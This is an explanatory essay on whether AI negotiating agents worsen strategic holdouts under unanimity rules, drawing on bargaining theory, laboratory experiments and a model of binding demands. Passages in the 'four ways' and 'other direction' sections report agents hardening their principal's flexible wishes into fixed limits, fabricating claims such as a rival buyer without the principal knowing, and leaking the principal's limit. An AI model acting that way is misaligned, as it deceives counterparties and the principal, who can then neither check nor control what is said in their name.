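# Do AI negotiating agents make strategic holdouts worse?

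## What a holdout is and how an AI agent could make one worse

A holdout is a party to a negotiation that refuses a deal that would leave it better off, in order to get a higher price for its consent. Holdouts matter most under a unanimity rule, which gives every party a veto. The European Union requires unanimous consent for some types of decision, and Miettinen and Vanberg (2024), in *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining*, name the World Trade Organization, the United Nations climate convention and NATO as bodies with similar difficulties. Private deals can also need everyone's consent, even without a written voting rule. For example, a developer who wants to build across several plots has to buy each of them. Kominers and Weyl (2012), in *Holdout in the Assembly of Complements*, describe the same problem in patent pools, debt settlements and the reassignment of radio spectrum.

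People often bargain through someone else. The person or group with the interest at stake is the principal, and whoever bargains for them is the delegate. *Sequential Bargaining, Land Assembly, and the Holdout Problem* (Miceli and Segerson, 2011) notes, for instance, that land developers commonly send secret buying agents so that sellers do not learn how large the project is. The delegate can now also be an AI agent, a program that writes messages and makes, accepts or refuses offers using a large language model, which is a system that learns from text to produce text. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes such agents handling scheduling, customer service and purchasing with little human supervision. If one of them bargains for a person who has a veto, it could change the price that person gets for saying yes and how often the group agrees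 at all.

### What a veto protects and what it costs

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave the classic account of this problem in their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. Its chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* compares two kinds of cost. External costs are what a member of a group expects to lose from decisions others make against his interest. They fall as more people are required to agree, and reach zero under unanimity, since nobody willingly consents to his own loss. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, plus the value of the bargains that fail. They rise with the number who must agree, and steeply as that number nears the whole group. A person choosing a rule before he knows which side of future disputes he will be on would pick the number that minimizes the sum of the two costs. That number is close to the whole group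 for decisions that could take his property, but may be much lower for ordinary public services.

A veto can protect every member without blocking every proposal that harms one of them. In the chapter *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock treat unanimous consent as a test of whether the members who gain from a change can pay those it harms enough to agree. If they cannot afford the least a harmed member would truly accept, the change does more harm than good.

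That right to compensation also makes holding out possible. Under unanimity each voter has "a monopoly of an essential resource (that is, his consent)", and can try to capture the entire gain from the agreement. With a smaller required majority, the others can turn to someone else when one member asks too much. The chapter *The Costs of Decision-Making* gives the example of towns where 20 per cent of nearby property owners must protest to block a zoning change. A stubborn owner there has reason to accept a reasonable payment, because he may not find enough neighbours to join his protest. The smallest step away from unanimity is an all-but-one rule, under which a proposal passes even if one party refuses.

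### Three owners and one buyer

Suppose three people own neighbouring plots and each values their own plot at 100. A buyer offers 390 for all three plots and won't buy fewer. If no agreement is reached, each owner keeps a plot worth 100, which is their fallback. Each owner's reservation value, the least they could accept without being worse off than at their fallback, is therefore 100. The sale creates a joint gain of 90 for the owners, and an equal split gives them 130 each.

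Now one owner insists on 150. The other two have reason to agree, because they can still get 120 each, which is better than keeping their land. The holdout gains 20 at his neighbours' expense, and the joint gain is still 90. He could demand up to 190 before the others had nothing to gain from selling. But if two owners insist on 150, only 90 remains for the third, who does better to keep her plot. The result is an impasse, meaning that the negotiation ends without agreement. Everyone stays at the fallback, and the joint gain of 90 is lost.

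The two holdouts needed to give up only 10 between them to make the sale acceptable to the third owner. A commitment can prevent that concession. In bargaining theory, a commitment is a step that makes it hard or impossible for a bargainer to accept less than a stated demand, such as a public vow never to sell below 150.

Each owner's gain over the fallback depends on what the neighbours do:

| The owner's choice | Neither neighbour demands 150 | One neighbour does | Both neighbours do |
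|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Take an equal share of what remains | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| Demand 150 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose each neighbour independently holds out with probability p. Demanding 150 then brings an average gain of 50(1 − p)², while taking an equal share brings 30(1 − p)² + 40p(1 − p). Demanding 150 therefore has the higher average gain when p is below one third. If all three owners hold out with probability one third, at least two do so in 7 cases out of 27, so about 26% of sales fail. If the probability rises to one half, half of sales fail. This example is invented and allows only two demands, but it shows how a moderate increase in holding out can nearly double the number of failed sales.

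The order of bargaining matters as well. Miceli and Segerson model a buyer who approaches the owners one at a time, splits the remaining gain evenly with each, and cannot undo a purchase. Suppose the full site is worth 390 to the buyer and anything less is worth nothing to him. Their method then gives prices of 61.25, 122.50 and 245 for the first, second and third plots. The last owner gets the most because the buyer has already sunk money into the other two plots. The total of 428.75 exceeds what the site is worth, so a buyer who foresees it never begins. For him to begin, the site would have to be worth 700, although the owners value their land at only 300 in all. Nobody in this model lies or misjudges anyone else's values. If the buyer can cancel earlier purchases, the problem disappears and each owner gets 122.50. An all-or-nothing offer protects the buyer in a similar way, and the remaining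 danger is then incompatible demands.

### Why a refusal is hard to read

When a buyer offers 130 a plot and one owner refuses, she may be holding out, waiting for 150 even though the land is worth only 100 to her. Or she may have grown up there and value it at 160. Selling would then leave her 30 worse off than her fallback, so her refusal would be a sincere objection. Or she may value the plot at 100 and falsely claim a childhood attachment. That would be a feigned objection, a claimed loss or concern that the party does not have, raised to gain a concession. An observer who sees only the refusal cannot tell which it is, because only she knows what the land is worth to her.

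The right response to her refusal depends on how much she truly values her land. If her true value is 160, the three plots together are worth 360 to their owners, and paying her 170 and each neighbour 110 leaves everyone better off. If it is 200, the total is 400, so the sale would destroy value and her veto rightly prevents it. If it is 100, paying her 170 rewards her for pretending and gives the neighbours a reason to do the same. One owner can also fit more than one category, since she may value her land at 160 and still refuse 170 in the hope of getting 185.

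Writers on land law make the same distinction under other names. Shavell (2007), in *Eminent Domain Versus Government Purchase of Land*, separates the "honest holdout", who will not sell for less than the land is worth to him, from the strategic kind. His model rules out strategic holdouts because the government makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, which owners refuse only when it is below their true value. Even so, the chance of buying every plot falls towards zero as the number of owners grows. Kominers and Weyl give the example of 100 sellers who are each 95% likely to accept a generous offer. The chance that all 100 accept is less than 1%. A rise in failed agreements is therefore, on its own, only weak evidence that strategic holdouts have become more common.

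Separating owners who only want a higher price from those who value their land above the offer requires changing what they gain by refusing. *Tender Offer Taking* (Bernstein, 2011) proposes a compulsory purchase procedure that makes acceptance the only sensible choice for the first group, so the remaining refusals should come from the second. The government may proceed only if enough owners accept, but no single owner keeps a veto. Laboratory experimenters can separate the groups more easily because they can assign each participant a value and check refusals against it.

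### Four ways an AI delegate could amplify a holdout

A principal may ask for more through an agent than he would in person. An owner who would settle for 130 face to face with his neighbours might tell his agent to ask for 150, perhaps because he won't have to defend the figure himself. To measure this, an experimenter can give two groups the same stakes, have one bargain directly and the other instruct an agent, and compare their demands.

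The agent may also push harder than it was asked to. Suppose the owner writes that he would like 150 but could live with 120, and the agent tells the neighbours that 150 is the lowest figure he can accept. Pan and colleagues use the term preference hardening for cases like this, where an agent presents its principal's flexible wish to the other side as a fixed limit. An agent can also invent facts. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), a study of bargaining by several OpenAI models, reports that some of them fabricated claims about their alternatives to a deal. The landowner's agent might, for example, invent a rival buyer. The neighbours would then face a feigned position that no person had chosen, and the owner might never hear of it. Comparing his private instructions with the agent's messages would reveal the discrepancy.

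Negotiating through a delegate can make a demand harder to withdraw. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a negotiator may gain by sending a delegate with a narrow and visible mandate. An AI agent with a written minimum and no authority to go below it fits that description. In the three-owner case, two such agents could lose a sale over a gap of 10 that their principals would have closed. Yet a principal can rewrite an agent's instructions in seconds, so the effect depends on whether the principal is following the talks and whether the other side believes the limit is real. Researchers can count how often negotiators lower their demands after a refusal, and how many negotiations fail even though the parties' true reservation values left room for a deal.

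Finally, AI agents may make objecting so easy that more people do it, and on more grounds. Drafting a persuasive objection takes time and some skill, which deters people with weak claims as well as people with real losses who lack the time or skill. If an agent writes the letter, both groups may come forward, so a rise in the number of objections would not by itself show that holding out has increased. A useful measure would also record how many separate grounds each objector raises and what share of them prove valid when checked.

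### Effects in the other direction

AI agents may instead concede too readily. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compares people, agents based on OpenAI's model GPT-4o, and purpose-built statistical agents in a bargaining game. The GPT-4o agents could match people's gains, but did so through "concessionary, acceptance-seeking proposals", whereas people tended to trade within limits of fairness. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) offers a candidate explanation based on how developers train these models. Human raters score a model's answers and tend to favour agreeable ones, which may give the model an incentive to yield early.

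GPT-4o is an old model, and the tendency may weaken as models improve. In simulated supply-chain negotiations, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) finds that a model's capability determines both how much of the available gain its agents realise and how reliably they avoid contracts worse than no deal. An agent that accepted 90 for a plot worth 100 would give up the protection the veto provides.

An agent might also reveal its principal's limit, which it usually needs to know, at least roughly, to bargain. If it reveals that the owner would accept 100, the others can offer 101 and wait. The danger is real, since Pan and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents failed to stay loyal to the users they represented.

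The most hopeful possibility is that agents find trades that people miss. The third owner was left with 90 after her neighbours each insisted on 150. Suppose that staying until the harvest is worth 20 to her, and that the buyer will not start building before spring. A late handover costs him nothing and brings her total to 110, so the sale goes through despite the two holdouts. So far, the evidence that agents can do this is discouraging. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents information about the other side's preferences. The agents represented those preferences accurately and early in their reasoning, but did not reliably get better deals from them, so an agent could know about the harvest and still not propose a later handover. When each agent had to state what it wanted in return for a concession, individual offers looked more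 strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient.

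## Laboratory land sales and votes: how people hold out for themselves

To judge whether AI agents make holdouts worse, we have to compare them with people who bargain for themselves. Laboratory experiments give the clearest comparison because the experimenters know what each participant gets if there is no deal. Some simulate land sales in which a buyer needs several plots, and in others small groups vote on how to divide a sum of money.

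### Refusing to sell

In *An Experimental Study of the Holdout Problem in a Multilateral Bargaining Game* (2009), Cadigan, Schmitt and colleagues ran six versions of a land-assembly game, varying the bargaining procedure, the number of periods and the cost of delay. Holding out was common under every procedure, and on average it raised the earnings of those who did it. When bargaining could run over several periods, both sides opened with tougher positions than when they had only one, but nearly all the sales eventually went through. The one-period versions wasted more of the possible gains. So when the parties could try again, holding out mostly changed who got the money and how long the deal took.

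Collins and Isaac (2012) report heavier losses in *Holdout*. Their land experiments varied what the parties knew and whether the buyer could use contingent contracts, which bind only if the other owners sell too. They conclude that holdouts can reliably cause large inefficiencies and prevent trades that would have benefited everyone.

A contingent contract protects the buyer from ending up with only some of the plots, but an owner may still have reason to refuse. Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) describes an experiment in which a sale went ahead only if enough owners accepted. An owner who refused could earn more than those who sold, so each owner would prefer that the others sell. An owner who expects too few acceptances also loses nothing by refusing. The experimenters added a refund bonus, which was paid to owners who had accepted if the sale then fell through. By the second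 half of the sessions, the bonus had raised acceptances by 35%, and groups reached the threshold nearly twice as often. Without the bonus, some owners may have refused because they expected others to refuse, though the bonus also makes accepting more attractive in itself. No single owner had a veto, because the sale could go ahead despite some refusals.

### Votes with and without a veto

Voting experiments show the effect of a veto more directly, because experimenters can run the same game under two rules. Miller and Vanberg, in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, put 48 Oxford students into groups of three to divide £20. Each member proposed a split, everyone voted on every proposal, and the computer randomly chose which proposal would count. If that proposal failed, the pot shrank by 10% and the group tried again. Proposals needed two of the three votes to pass for half the students,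 and all three for the other half.

A player who turns down the first proposal can expect, on average, a third of the remaining £18. In the standard theory, a player who cares only about money should therefore accept anything above £6 under either rule. The theory also predicts that every first proposal passes, but only 87% passed under majority rule and 70% under unanimity. Part of that gap arises because unanimity requires three yes votes and majority rule only two, but individuals were also more likely to refuse a low offer under unanimity. When a proposal gave them about £6, 64% refused it under unanimity and 48% under majority rule. About 90% accepted better offers under both rules, much as the theory predicts.

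Negotiators seldom have equal fallbacks, and inequality makes unanimity much harder to reach. In *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values* (Miller, Montero and Vanberg, 2017), groups of three divided 100 tokens. After each failed vote, there was a one-in-three chance that the talks would end and everyone would get their fallback. The three players' fallbacks were all 20 in some games, and 0, 20 and 40, or 0, 0 and 60, in others. The table compares the share of first-round proposals that passed in these games with the results of the £20 game and of a later experiment on group size, *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (Miller and Vanberg, 2014).

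| Experiment | Group | Cost of a failed proposal | Majority | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Miller and Vanberg, £20 game | 3 people | Pot shrinks by 10% | 87% | 70% |
| Miller and Vanberg, group size | 3 people | Pot shrinks by half | 88% | 74% |
| Miller and Vanberg, group size | 7 people | Pot shrinks by half | 75% | 67% |
| Miller and colleagues | 3 people, fallbacks 20, 20, 20 | One-in-three risk of collapse | 77% | 46% |
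| Miller and colleagues | 3 people, fallbacks 0, 20, 40 | One-in-three risk of collapse | 78% | 30% |
| Miller and colleagues | 3 people, fallbacks 0, 0, 60 | One-in-three risk of collapse | 79% | 38% |

Groups that fail the first vote can still reach a deal in later rounds. If they kept passing proposals at the same rate as in the first vote, 28% of the unanimity groups with equal fallbacks would end without a deal, as would 44% of those with fallbacks of 0, 20 and 40. Under majority rule, about 9% would fail in both cases. Some of the extra failures under unanimity come from sincere objections rather than holdouts. Players with a fallback of 60 received offers averaging 51, which is less than they would get without a deal.

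In the group-size experiment, 74% of proposals passed under unanimity in groups of three, where two people had to respond to the proposer, and 67% passed in groups of seven, where six did. If those six had each refused as often as people in the smaller groups, and independently of one another, only about 41% would have passed. Refusals probably clustered on the same unpopular proposals, so each additional person with a veto lowered the pass rate by less than the one before.

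All these games imposed a strict sequence of proposals and votes, which might itself cause delay. Tremewan and Vanberg (2018), in *Voting rules in multilateral bargaining*, removed that structure. Their participants in Vienna divided a pot worth €30 by clicking on possible splits, and anyone could propose, agree or withdraw at any moment. The pot shrank by 10% every ten seconds. Even so, 46% of groups under unanimity took more than ten seconds to agree, compared with 25% under majority rule. Unanimity groups lost 15% of the money to delay, and majority groups lost 4%.

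In return for that loss, the unanimity rule gave players more protection against being left out of a deal. Ninety per cent of agreements under unanimity were equal three-way splits, whereas 72% of majority agreements gave one player nothing. That share rose as players gained experience, from 37% in the first game to 84% in the last. Players took home an average of 32% of the original pot under majority rule and 28% under unanimity, but under majority rule they also ran a large risk of getting nothing. People seem to notice this trade-off when they can choose the rule themselves. In Hoffer and Niederjohn's *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent* (2025), groups that picked their own voting rule tended towards less restrictive ones when decisions were costly to reach and members had little to fear from one another.

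Delay can also be useful. In all the games above, the pot could only shrink or vanish. When the pot may grow, a majority can settle too early, a point that *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* attributes to earlier theoretical work by Eraslan and Merlo.

### Whether refusing pays

Cadigan and colleagues found that holding out paid on average in their land experiments, but in the voting game with a risk of collapse, it often did not. Miller and colleagues calculate that, with equal fallbacks of 20, refusing a proposal under unanimity was worth about 26 tokens on average, counting both the chance of a later deal and the chance of collapse. Yet roughly four in ten responders refused an offer of 30. Players who cast the only no vote lost a little on average if their fallback was 20, and a lot if it was zero.

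In the Vienna experiment, too, people who regularly asked for more than an equal share earned less. By Tremewan and Vanberg's estimates, someone who always did so under unanimity would earn about 8% of the original pot less than someone who only ever clicked on the equal split. Under majority rule the loss was about 30%, so a veto greatly reduced the loss from greed. Always asking for less than an equal share under unanimity led to a larger loss, about 26%. People chose their own strategies, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap.

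Stubborn players occasionally won a larger share. In 19 of the 191 unanimous agreements the split was unequal, and 18 of those came after the pot had begun to shrink. Most of the players who got more had never clicked on a split that gave them a third or less. But a holdout who gets five twelfths of the pot after two cuts of 10% ends up with only slightly more than an immediate third, and after three cuts he ends up with less. To come out ahead, he has to win within thirty seconds. The average unanimity game lasted 24 seconds.

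Differences in the risk of refusing probably explain much of the disagreement. Nearly all of the multi-period land sales closed in the end, so an owner could refuse once and still expect a deal. In the game with fallbacks, every failed vote risked ending the talks. Another possibility is that some people who refuse are not trying to raise their price. *A Behavioral Model of Multilateral Bargaining and Holdout* assumes that some responders bargain strategically, while others accept any offer above a personal minimum and reject the rest. That minimum can be well above the fallback. A delegate who bargained dispassionately for such a person might refuse less often than she would.

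### What restrains people

Under majority rule, people keep their demands modest because they fear being left out of the next proposal. Miller and Vanberg think the absence of that fear under unanimity may explain the extra refusals. They could track 22 people who refused an offer under unanimity into the next round. The rejected offers averaged 28% of the pot, and the next offers averaged 32%. Because the pot had shrunk between rounds, the average offer rose only from £5.60 to £5.76, while the delay cost the group £2.

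Refusing an offer can pay better when nobody knows what the others would accept. Miller and colleagues found that under unanimity, players with fallbacks of 0, 20 and 40 received average offers of 20, 29 and 42, so it would help to appear to have a high fallback. *Legislative bargaining with private information* (Piazolo and Vanberg, 2025) tested whether people exploit this. A proposer had two rounds to buy the votes of two responders whose fallbacks she didn't know. If she needed both votes, a responder who refused in the first round could suggest that his fallback was high, even if it wasn't. The experiment confirmed that responders had this motive to refuse under unanimity, and agreement was less likely than under majority rule.

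A sense of fairness restrains people's demands, but it also leads them to reject unequal offers. When players had equal fallbacks and everyone had to agree, Miller and colleagues found that 85% of equal splits passed. The rate fell to 57% when the proposer kept 36 tokens and gave the others 32 each, and to 38% when the split was 40, 30 and 30. The norm can also weaken with experience. In the £20 experiment, about half the proposals in the first majority game were equal three-way splits, but the share stayed below 15% in the last ten games, as players learned that they needed only one partner.

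Participants treated each other more fairly when they had earned the money. In *Legislative bargaining with joint production* (Merkel and Vanberg, 2019), they first completed a task, and their results determined how much there was to divide. Few then tried to cut anyone out, even under majority rule, and proposals fell between an equal split and one in proportion to each person's contribution. The voting game was otherwise of the same kind, so this comes close to isolating the participants' restraint. It also suggests that games with free money underestimate how much people respect each other's claims in ordinary life, where most of what they bargain over belongs to somebody.

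Impatience is a less dependable check on holding out. Cadigan and colleagues found that both sides bargained less aggressively when delay cost money. Miller and Vanberg also cite an experiment by Fréchette and colleagues in which first proposals failed more often when the pot did not shrink than when it halved. But the table shows almost the same pass rates for a 10% loss as for a 50% loss. One reason may be that proposers can also ask for more when a refusal is expensive, which offsets the responders' greater eagerness to settle. Someone who bargains through an agent loses just as much money when the pot shrinks, but is largely spared the tedium of waiting.

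The evidence on open communication is mixed. In Agranov and Tergiman's experiment, as summarised by Miller and colleagues, letting groups talk before voting under unanimity eliminated the costly delays and made the splits more equal. In the experiment in *Legislative bargaining with costly communication*, every second of talk raised the chance that the game would end before anyone could make a proposal. Groups under unanimity talked for longer than groups under majority rule, and so ran a greater risk of losing the deal. The two results are compatible if conversation counts as delay, since talk can prevent failed votes and still take time. Talk does not guarantee a sale either. Holdouts still caused large losses in Collins and Isaac's experiment, although its online appendix shows that buyers and sellers could chat.

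Discomfort at refusing someone face to face is the restraint an AI delegate would most obviously remove, but these voting experiments did not test it. In the group-size study, Miller and Vanberg seated participants at visually isolated terminals. The others in a group could see that player B, say, had refused, but not who player B was. If people find it harder to say no in person, neighbours who meet would refuse less often than the participants in the table above. An experiment that compared AI delegates only with anonymous people at screens could then find little difference, even if delegation made holdouts considerably worse for groups that used to meet.

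## A model of binding demands under a unanimity rule

People in the land and voting experiments could soften their position after a refusal, but economists have also modelled groups in which some members cannot do so.

### Gaining by giving up the power to concede

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) gives the classic account of why a bargainer might limit his own options. In its example, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and the seller knows it. If the buyer merely announces that he will not pay more than $16,000, the seller has little reason to believe him. But the buyer can make an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. The seller can see that the buyer would refuse to pay more, and does best to accept $16,000.

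A delegate can commit the buyer to a price, as the bet does. The buyer might be an agent whose board has authorised at most $16,000. If the directors cannot meet again for several months, and the seller knows it, the seller has no reason to plead with the agent. The instructions must be hard to change, and the other side must be able to see that they are. Otherwise the principal has given up flexibility for nothing. A delegate with its own interests can also be more believable than its principal. An insurance company has a reputation to protect in later cases, so its threat to go to court is more believable than a private driver's.

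The seller could respond by paying the third party to release the buyer from the bet. He could also argue that the buyer's commitment doesn't apply, for instance because it rests on an ambiguous phrase like "proportionate contributions". Or he could commit himself to $19,000 first. Schelling imagines two people who bargain by letter, where a signature binds the writer immediately but the other person learns of it only on delivery. If both sign before either letter arrives, both are bound to incompatible demands and there is no sale.

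The economist Vincent Crawford turned parts of this argument into a formal model in 1982. Two bargainers state their demands, and each then learns privately how much they would lose by backing down. Crawford showed that they may fail to agree, and that this risk is unavoidable when backing down is unlikely to mean a large loss (Dutta 2011, *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*). Each bargainer is then tempted to demand a lot because the other will probably be able to give way, and occasionally neither can.

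### How a round of bargaining works

Miettinen and Vanberg extended the idea to groups of three or more and compared voting rules. Their players divide a fixed sum, such as the three landowners' joint gain of 90 from selling their plots. All amounts below are gains over the fallback, so an equal split gives each owner 30.

A round begins with a commitment stage, in which all owners simultaneously name the smallest share they will vote for. Each demand then binds with probability ρ, independently of the others. With probability 1 − ρ it fails, and the owner is free to accept less. Miettinen and Vanberg call this a loophole. For example, a government in climate talks might justify its demand by its emissions per head, then lose that justification when new data show that its emissions are higher than it thought. Before the bargaining starts, everyone sees which demands bind.

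A randomly chosen owner then proposes a division, and the group votes on it. An owner with a binding demand must reject any share below it, even when proposing. An owner with a loophole accepts any offer worth at least as much as waiting for another round. If the proposal fails, a new round begins and everyone makes a new demand. Money that arrives one round later is worth only δ (delta) times as much, so with δ = 0.9, each failed round reduces its value by 10%.

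### Why everyone may demand too much

Suppose ρ is 0.5 and δ is 0.9. The game then has an equilibrium (a set of plans from which nobody gains by deviating alone) in which every owner demands about 41. Waiting for another round is worth about 24.5 to each owner. One binding demand of 41 leaves 49, just enough to give two flexible neighbours 24.5 each. Two binding demands leave only 8 for the third owner, who would rather wait.

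A deal is therefore possible only if at most one demand binds. The probability of that in any round is

P = (1 − ρ)³ + 3ρ(1 − ρ)².

The first term is the chance that all three demands fail, and the second is the chance that exactly one binds. At ρ = 0.5, P is 50%.

The expected value of the deal follows from P. Call this value V, measured as a share of the joint gain. With probability P the owners agree now and get all of it. Otherwise they face the same situation one round later, when it is worth δV. So V = P + δ(1 − P)V, which gives

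V = P / (1 − δ(1 − P)).

At ρ = 0.5 this is 0.91, so delay costs the owners 9% of the joint gain on average. The loss is much larger when demands bind more often:

| Chance that a demand binds (ρ) | Each owner's demand | Chance of a deal in each round | Average number of rounds | Share of joint gain left after delay |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2 | 37 | 90% | 1.1 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 41 | 50% | 2.0 | 91% |
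| 0.8 | 61 | 10.4% | 9.6 | 54% |
| 0.9 | 78 | 2.8% | 36 | 22% |

The demands grow with ρ because flexible owners settle for less when a long expected delay makes waiting less attractive. This leaves more for an owner whose demand binds. At ρ = 0.8, a lone owner with a binding demand gets 61 and the neighbours get 14.5 each, and the agreement also comes late.

At ρ = 0.5, an owner who demands 41 has no reason to change her demand. If she raised it, even two flexible neighbours would refuse to pay. A small cut wouldn't help either, because two binding demands would still leave too little for the third owner. To make a deal possible alongside one neighbour's binding 41, she would have to come down to 24.5. She can expect that much from waiting, so she would gain nothing and lose her chance of getting 41. Miettinen and Vanberg prove that this reasoning holds for any value of ρ and any number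 of players, so the equilibrium with maximal demands always exists under a unanimity rule.

### When moderate demands can last

There may also be a better equilibrium, in which each owner demands 30 and they agree in the first round even if all three demands bind. Loopholes could undermine it. Waiting is worth 27 to each owner in this equilibrium, so an owner whose demand fails will accept 27 instead of 30. The proposer gets the other 3, and another owner might demand 33 in the hope of getting it instead.

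Suppose he does so and his demand binds. He gains 3 if someone else is the proposer and at least one neighbour has a loophole, which happens with probability ⅔(1 − ρ²). With probability ρ², both neighbours' demands bind and the round fails, so he loses 3 because he can then expect only 27. The higher demand raises his expected payoff if ⅔(1 − ρ²) is greater than ρ², which means ρ must be below √(2/5), about 0.63. On average, he gains 0.75 at ρ = 0.5 and loses 1.2 at ρ = 0.8.

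Moderate demands can therefore last only if commitments are fairly reliable. Below the threshold, every equilibrium in which players use the same strategy each round involves delay. Miettinen and Vanberg report that when three players state their demands in turn, instead of all at once, an efficient equilibrium also requires ρ to be large enough.

The threshold rises with group size because a larger group is more likely to include someone with a loophole that the others can exploit. For n players, the threshold is ((n − 1)/(2n − 1))^(1/(n − 1)). The next table gives its value for several group sizes, along with the results of maximal demands at ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.9. The last row is for a group with as many members as the European Union.

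| Group size | Lowest ρ at which moderate demands can last | Chance of a deal in each round with maximal demands | Share of joint gain left after delay |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 0.63 | 50% | 91% |
| 5 | 0.82 | 19% | 70% |
| 10 | 0.92 | 1.1% | 10% |
| 27 | 0.97 | below 0.001% | below 0.001% |

When both equilibria exist, the theory does not predict which one a group will reach. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) gives some grounds for optimism. In its laboratory experiment, pairs of people divided €12, and if they failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder nothing. In one version, the responder could first announce a binding minimum. In theory she should have claimed €10, but responders typically asked for about half. When both players could commit at the same time, responders' demands clustered more tightly around half. In the late rounds, pairs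 in both versions realised nearly all the possible gains, whereas pairs who could not commit still lost a substantial part of them.

These were two-person games in which every commitment was certain to bind and an even split was an obvious agreement. In a large group whose members have unequal fallbacks, no split is obvious, and some commitments may fail.

### Why one dispensable vote is enough

The incentives change if a proposal can pass without one of the votes. With three owners, an all-but-one rule is the same as majority rule, so the proposer needs only one partner. If both neighbours have binding demands of 41, either can ensure that the proposer will choose them by asking for slightly less, which gives the other a reason to go lower still. This undercutting stops only when demands no longer exceed the value of waiting, at which point the commitments have no effect.

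Miettinen and Vanberg prove that under every rule weaker than unanimity, whatever the size of the group, the first proposal passes and nothing is lost to delay. In a group of ten under an all-but-one rule, the proposer offers eight members what they would expect to get by waiting and leaves out the ninth. The proof doesn't depend on ρ, so an all-but-one rule would remove the harm from binding demands no matter how reliable AI delegates made those demands.

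The drawback is that the shares are unequal. With three owners and δ = 0.9, the proposer gets 63, the chosen partner 27 and the third owner nothing. Most agreements under majority rule in the Vienna experiment also left one player with nothing. Each owner's expected share is 30 before the proposer is chosen at random, but the moderate equilibrium under unanimity would have given each of them close to 30 for certain.

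Being left out is also harmless by assumption in this model, because a member who gets nothing is no worse off than at the fallback. Outside the model, a weaker rule exposes members to the external costs that Buchanan and Tullock described. Miettinen and Vanberg acknowledge this, but suggest that the EU might accept an all-but-one rule more readily than its existing qualified majority rule. Under the existing rule, 55% of the member states can usually pass a proposal if they represent 65% of the population. An all-but-one rule could override only one member at a time, though that member's objection may be sincere.

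### Assumptions behind the result

The model leaves out much of what makes real objections difficult. It assumes that every player knows what a deal is worth to the others, so nobody can feign an objection. Bargaining among many parties who don't know each other's values is a separate problem. The players also divide a fixed sum, which rules out trades such as the late handover.

Miettinen and Vanberg let commitments last only one round because longer ones make the mathematics unmanageable in large groups. An AI agent's written minimum, however, could stay in place for weeks. Longer relationships can soften demands. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (2025) analyses two players who bargain repeatedly and whose past agreements shape later ones. If they are patient and the cost of commitment is low, there are equilibria in which both commit to half the surplus in almost every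 period. But in Ellingsen and Miettinen's two-person model in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (2008), a low cost of commitment is compatible with a high probability of conflict.

The model also simplifies by keeping ρ the same for every demand, however greedy. In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, Dutta (2023) instead lets the strength of a commitment depend on what the players ask for. The model further assumes that demands fail independently, which may be wrong for AI delegates. If several owners used the same language model, an argument that persuaded one agent might persuade them all.

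### What an AI delegate does to the strength of a commitment

Miettinen and Vanberg do not discuss AI, so applying their model to AI delegates is an inference. Using an AI delegate could raise or lower ρ, depending on how the principal sets up the agent.

Suppose a landowner's agent uses ordinary code to reject any offer below 150. No argument about fairness can change that limit, and tiredness or embarrassment will not make the agent give way. If the owner also stays out of reach until the buyer's deadline, nobody can lower the demand in time, as with Schelling's example of a board of directors that cannot meet. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews experiments with such delegates and concludes that delegation seems to work as a commitment because it stops people from changing course in response to what others do during the game.

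She could strengthen the commitment by placing money in escrow that she would forfeit if she sold for less. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) includes escrow payments and legal contracts among the commitment devices that developers could connect to AI agents. These devices are meant to help agents cooperate, but a holdout can use them too. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that AI systems able to make commitments could also enable extortion and brinkmanship, and could prevent people from stepping in when the stakes are high.

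A minimum that exists only in a language model's instructions is weaker, because the other side may be able to talk the model out of it. Even a limit in code binds the owner only if she cannot edit it. Mandates can change during a negotiation. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that bargain for a simulated user, gives each agent one threshold for what it may accept alone and another for what it must refer to the user. In 30% of situations, the user tightens this mandate partway through. An owner who can tighten a limit can usually loosen it too. A neighbour who knows this has good reason to ask the agent to check with the owner before he gives way.

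The neighbour also needs to be able to verify the limit. Game theorists have studied players who commit themselves by showing each other the source code of the programs that will act for them. *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that this runs into difficulty if the other side cannot inspect all the code, or if the owner can modify it after the inspection. A neighbour who sees only an agent's messages cannot inspect the code or tell whether the owner has changed it, so he has little reason to believe the agent when it writes "final offer". If the limit is real but he does not believe it, the owner's agent will refuse workable deals, and its firmness will win her no concessions.

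If AI delegates raised ρ from 0.5 to 0.8, three owners could end up better or worse off. If they make maximal demands, the share of the gain they can expect to keep falls from 91% to 54%. But moderate demands, which would secure the whole gain, can last at 0.8 and could not at 0.5. For a group of ten, moderate demands still cannot last, because 0.8 is below the group's threshold of 0.92. If the ten make maximal demands, their chance of a deal in any round falls from about 1% to almost zero.

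Easy reprogramming has the opposite effects. If it lowered ρ from 0.8 to 0.2, moderate demands would no longer be an equilibrium for three owners, but even with maximal demands the owners would lose only about 1% of the gain. An owner's ability to change her mind therefore helps protect a group that cannot count on everyone being moderate.

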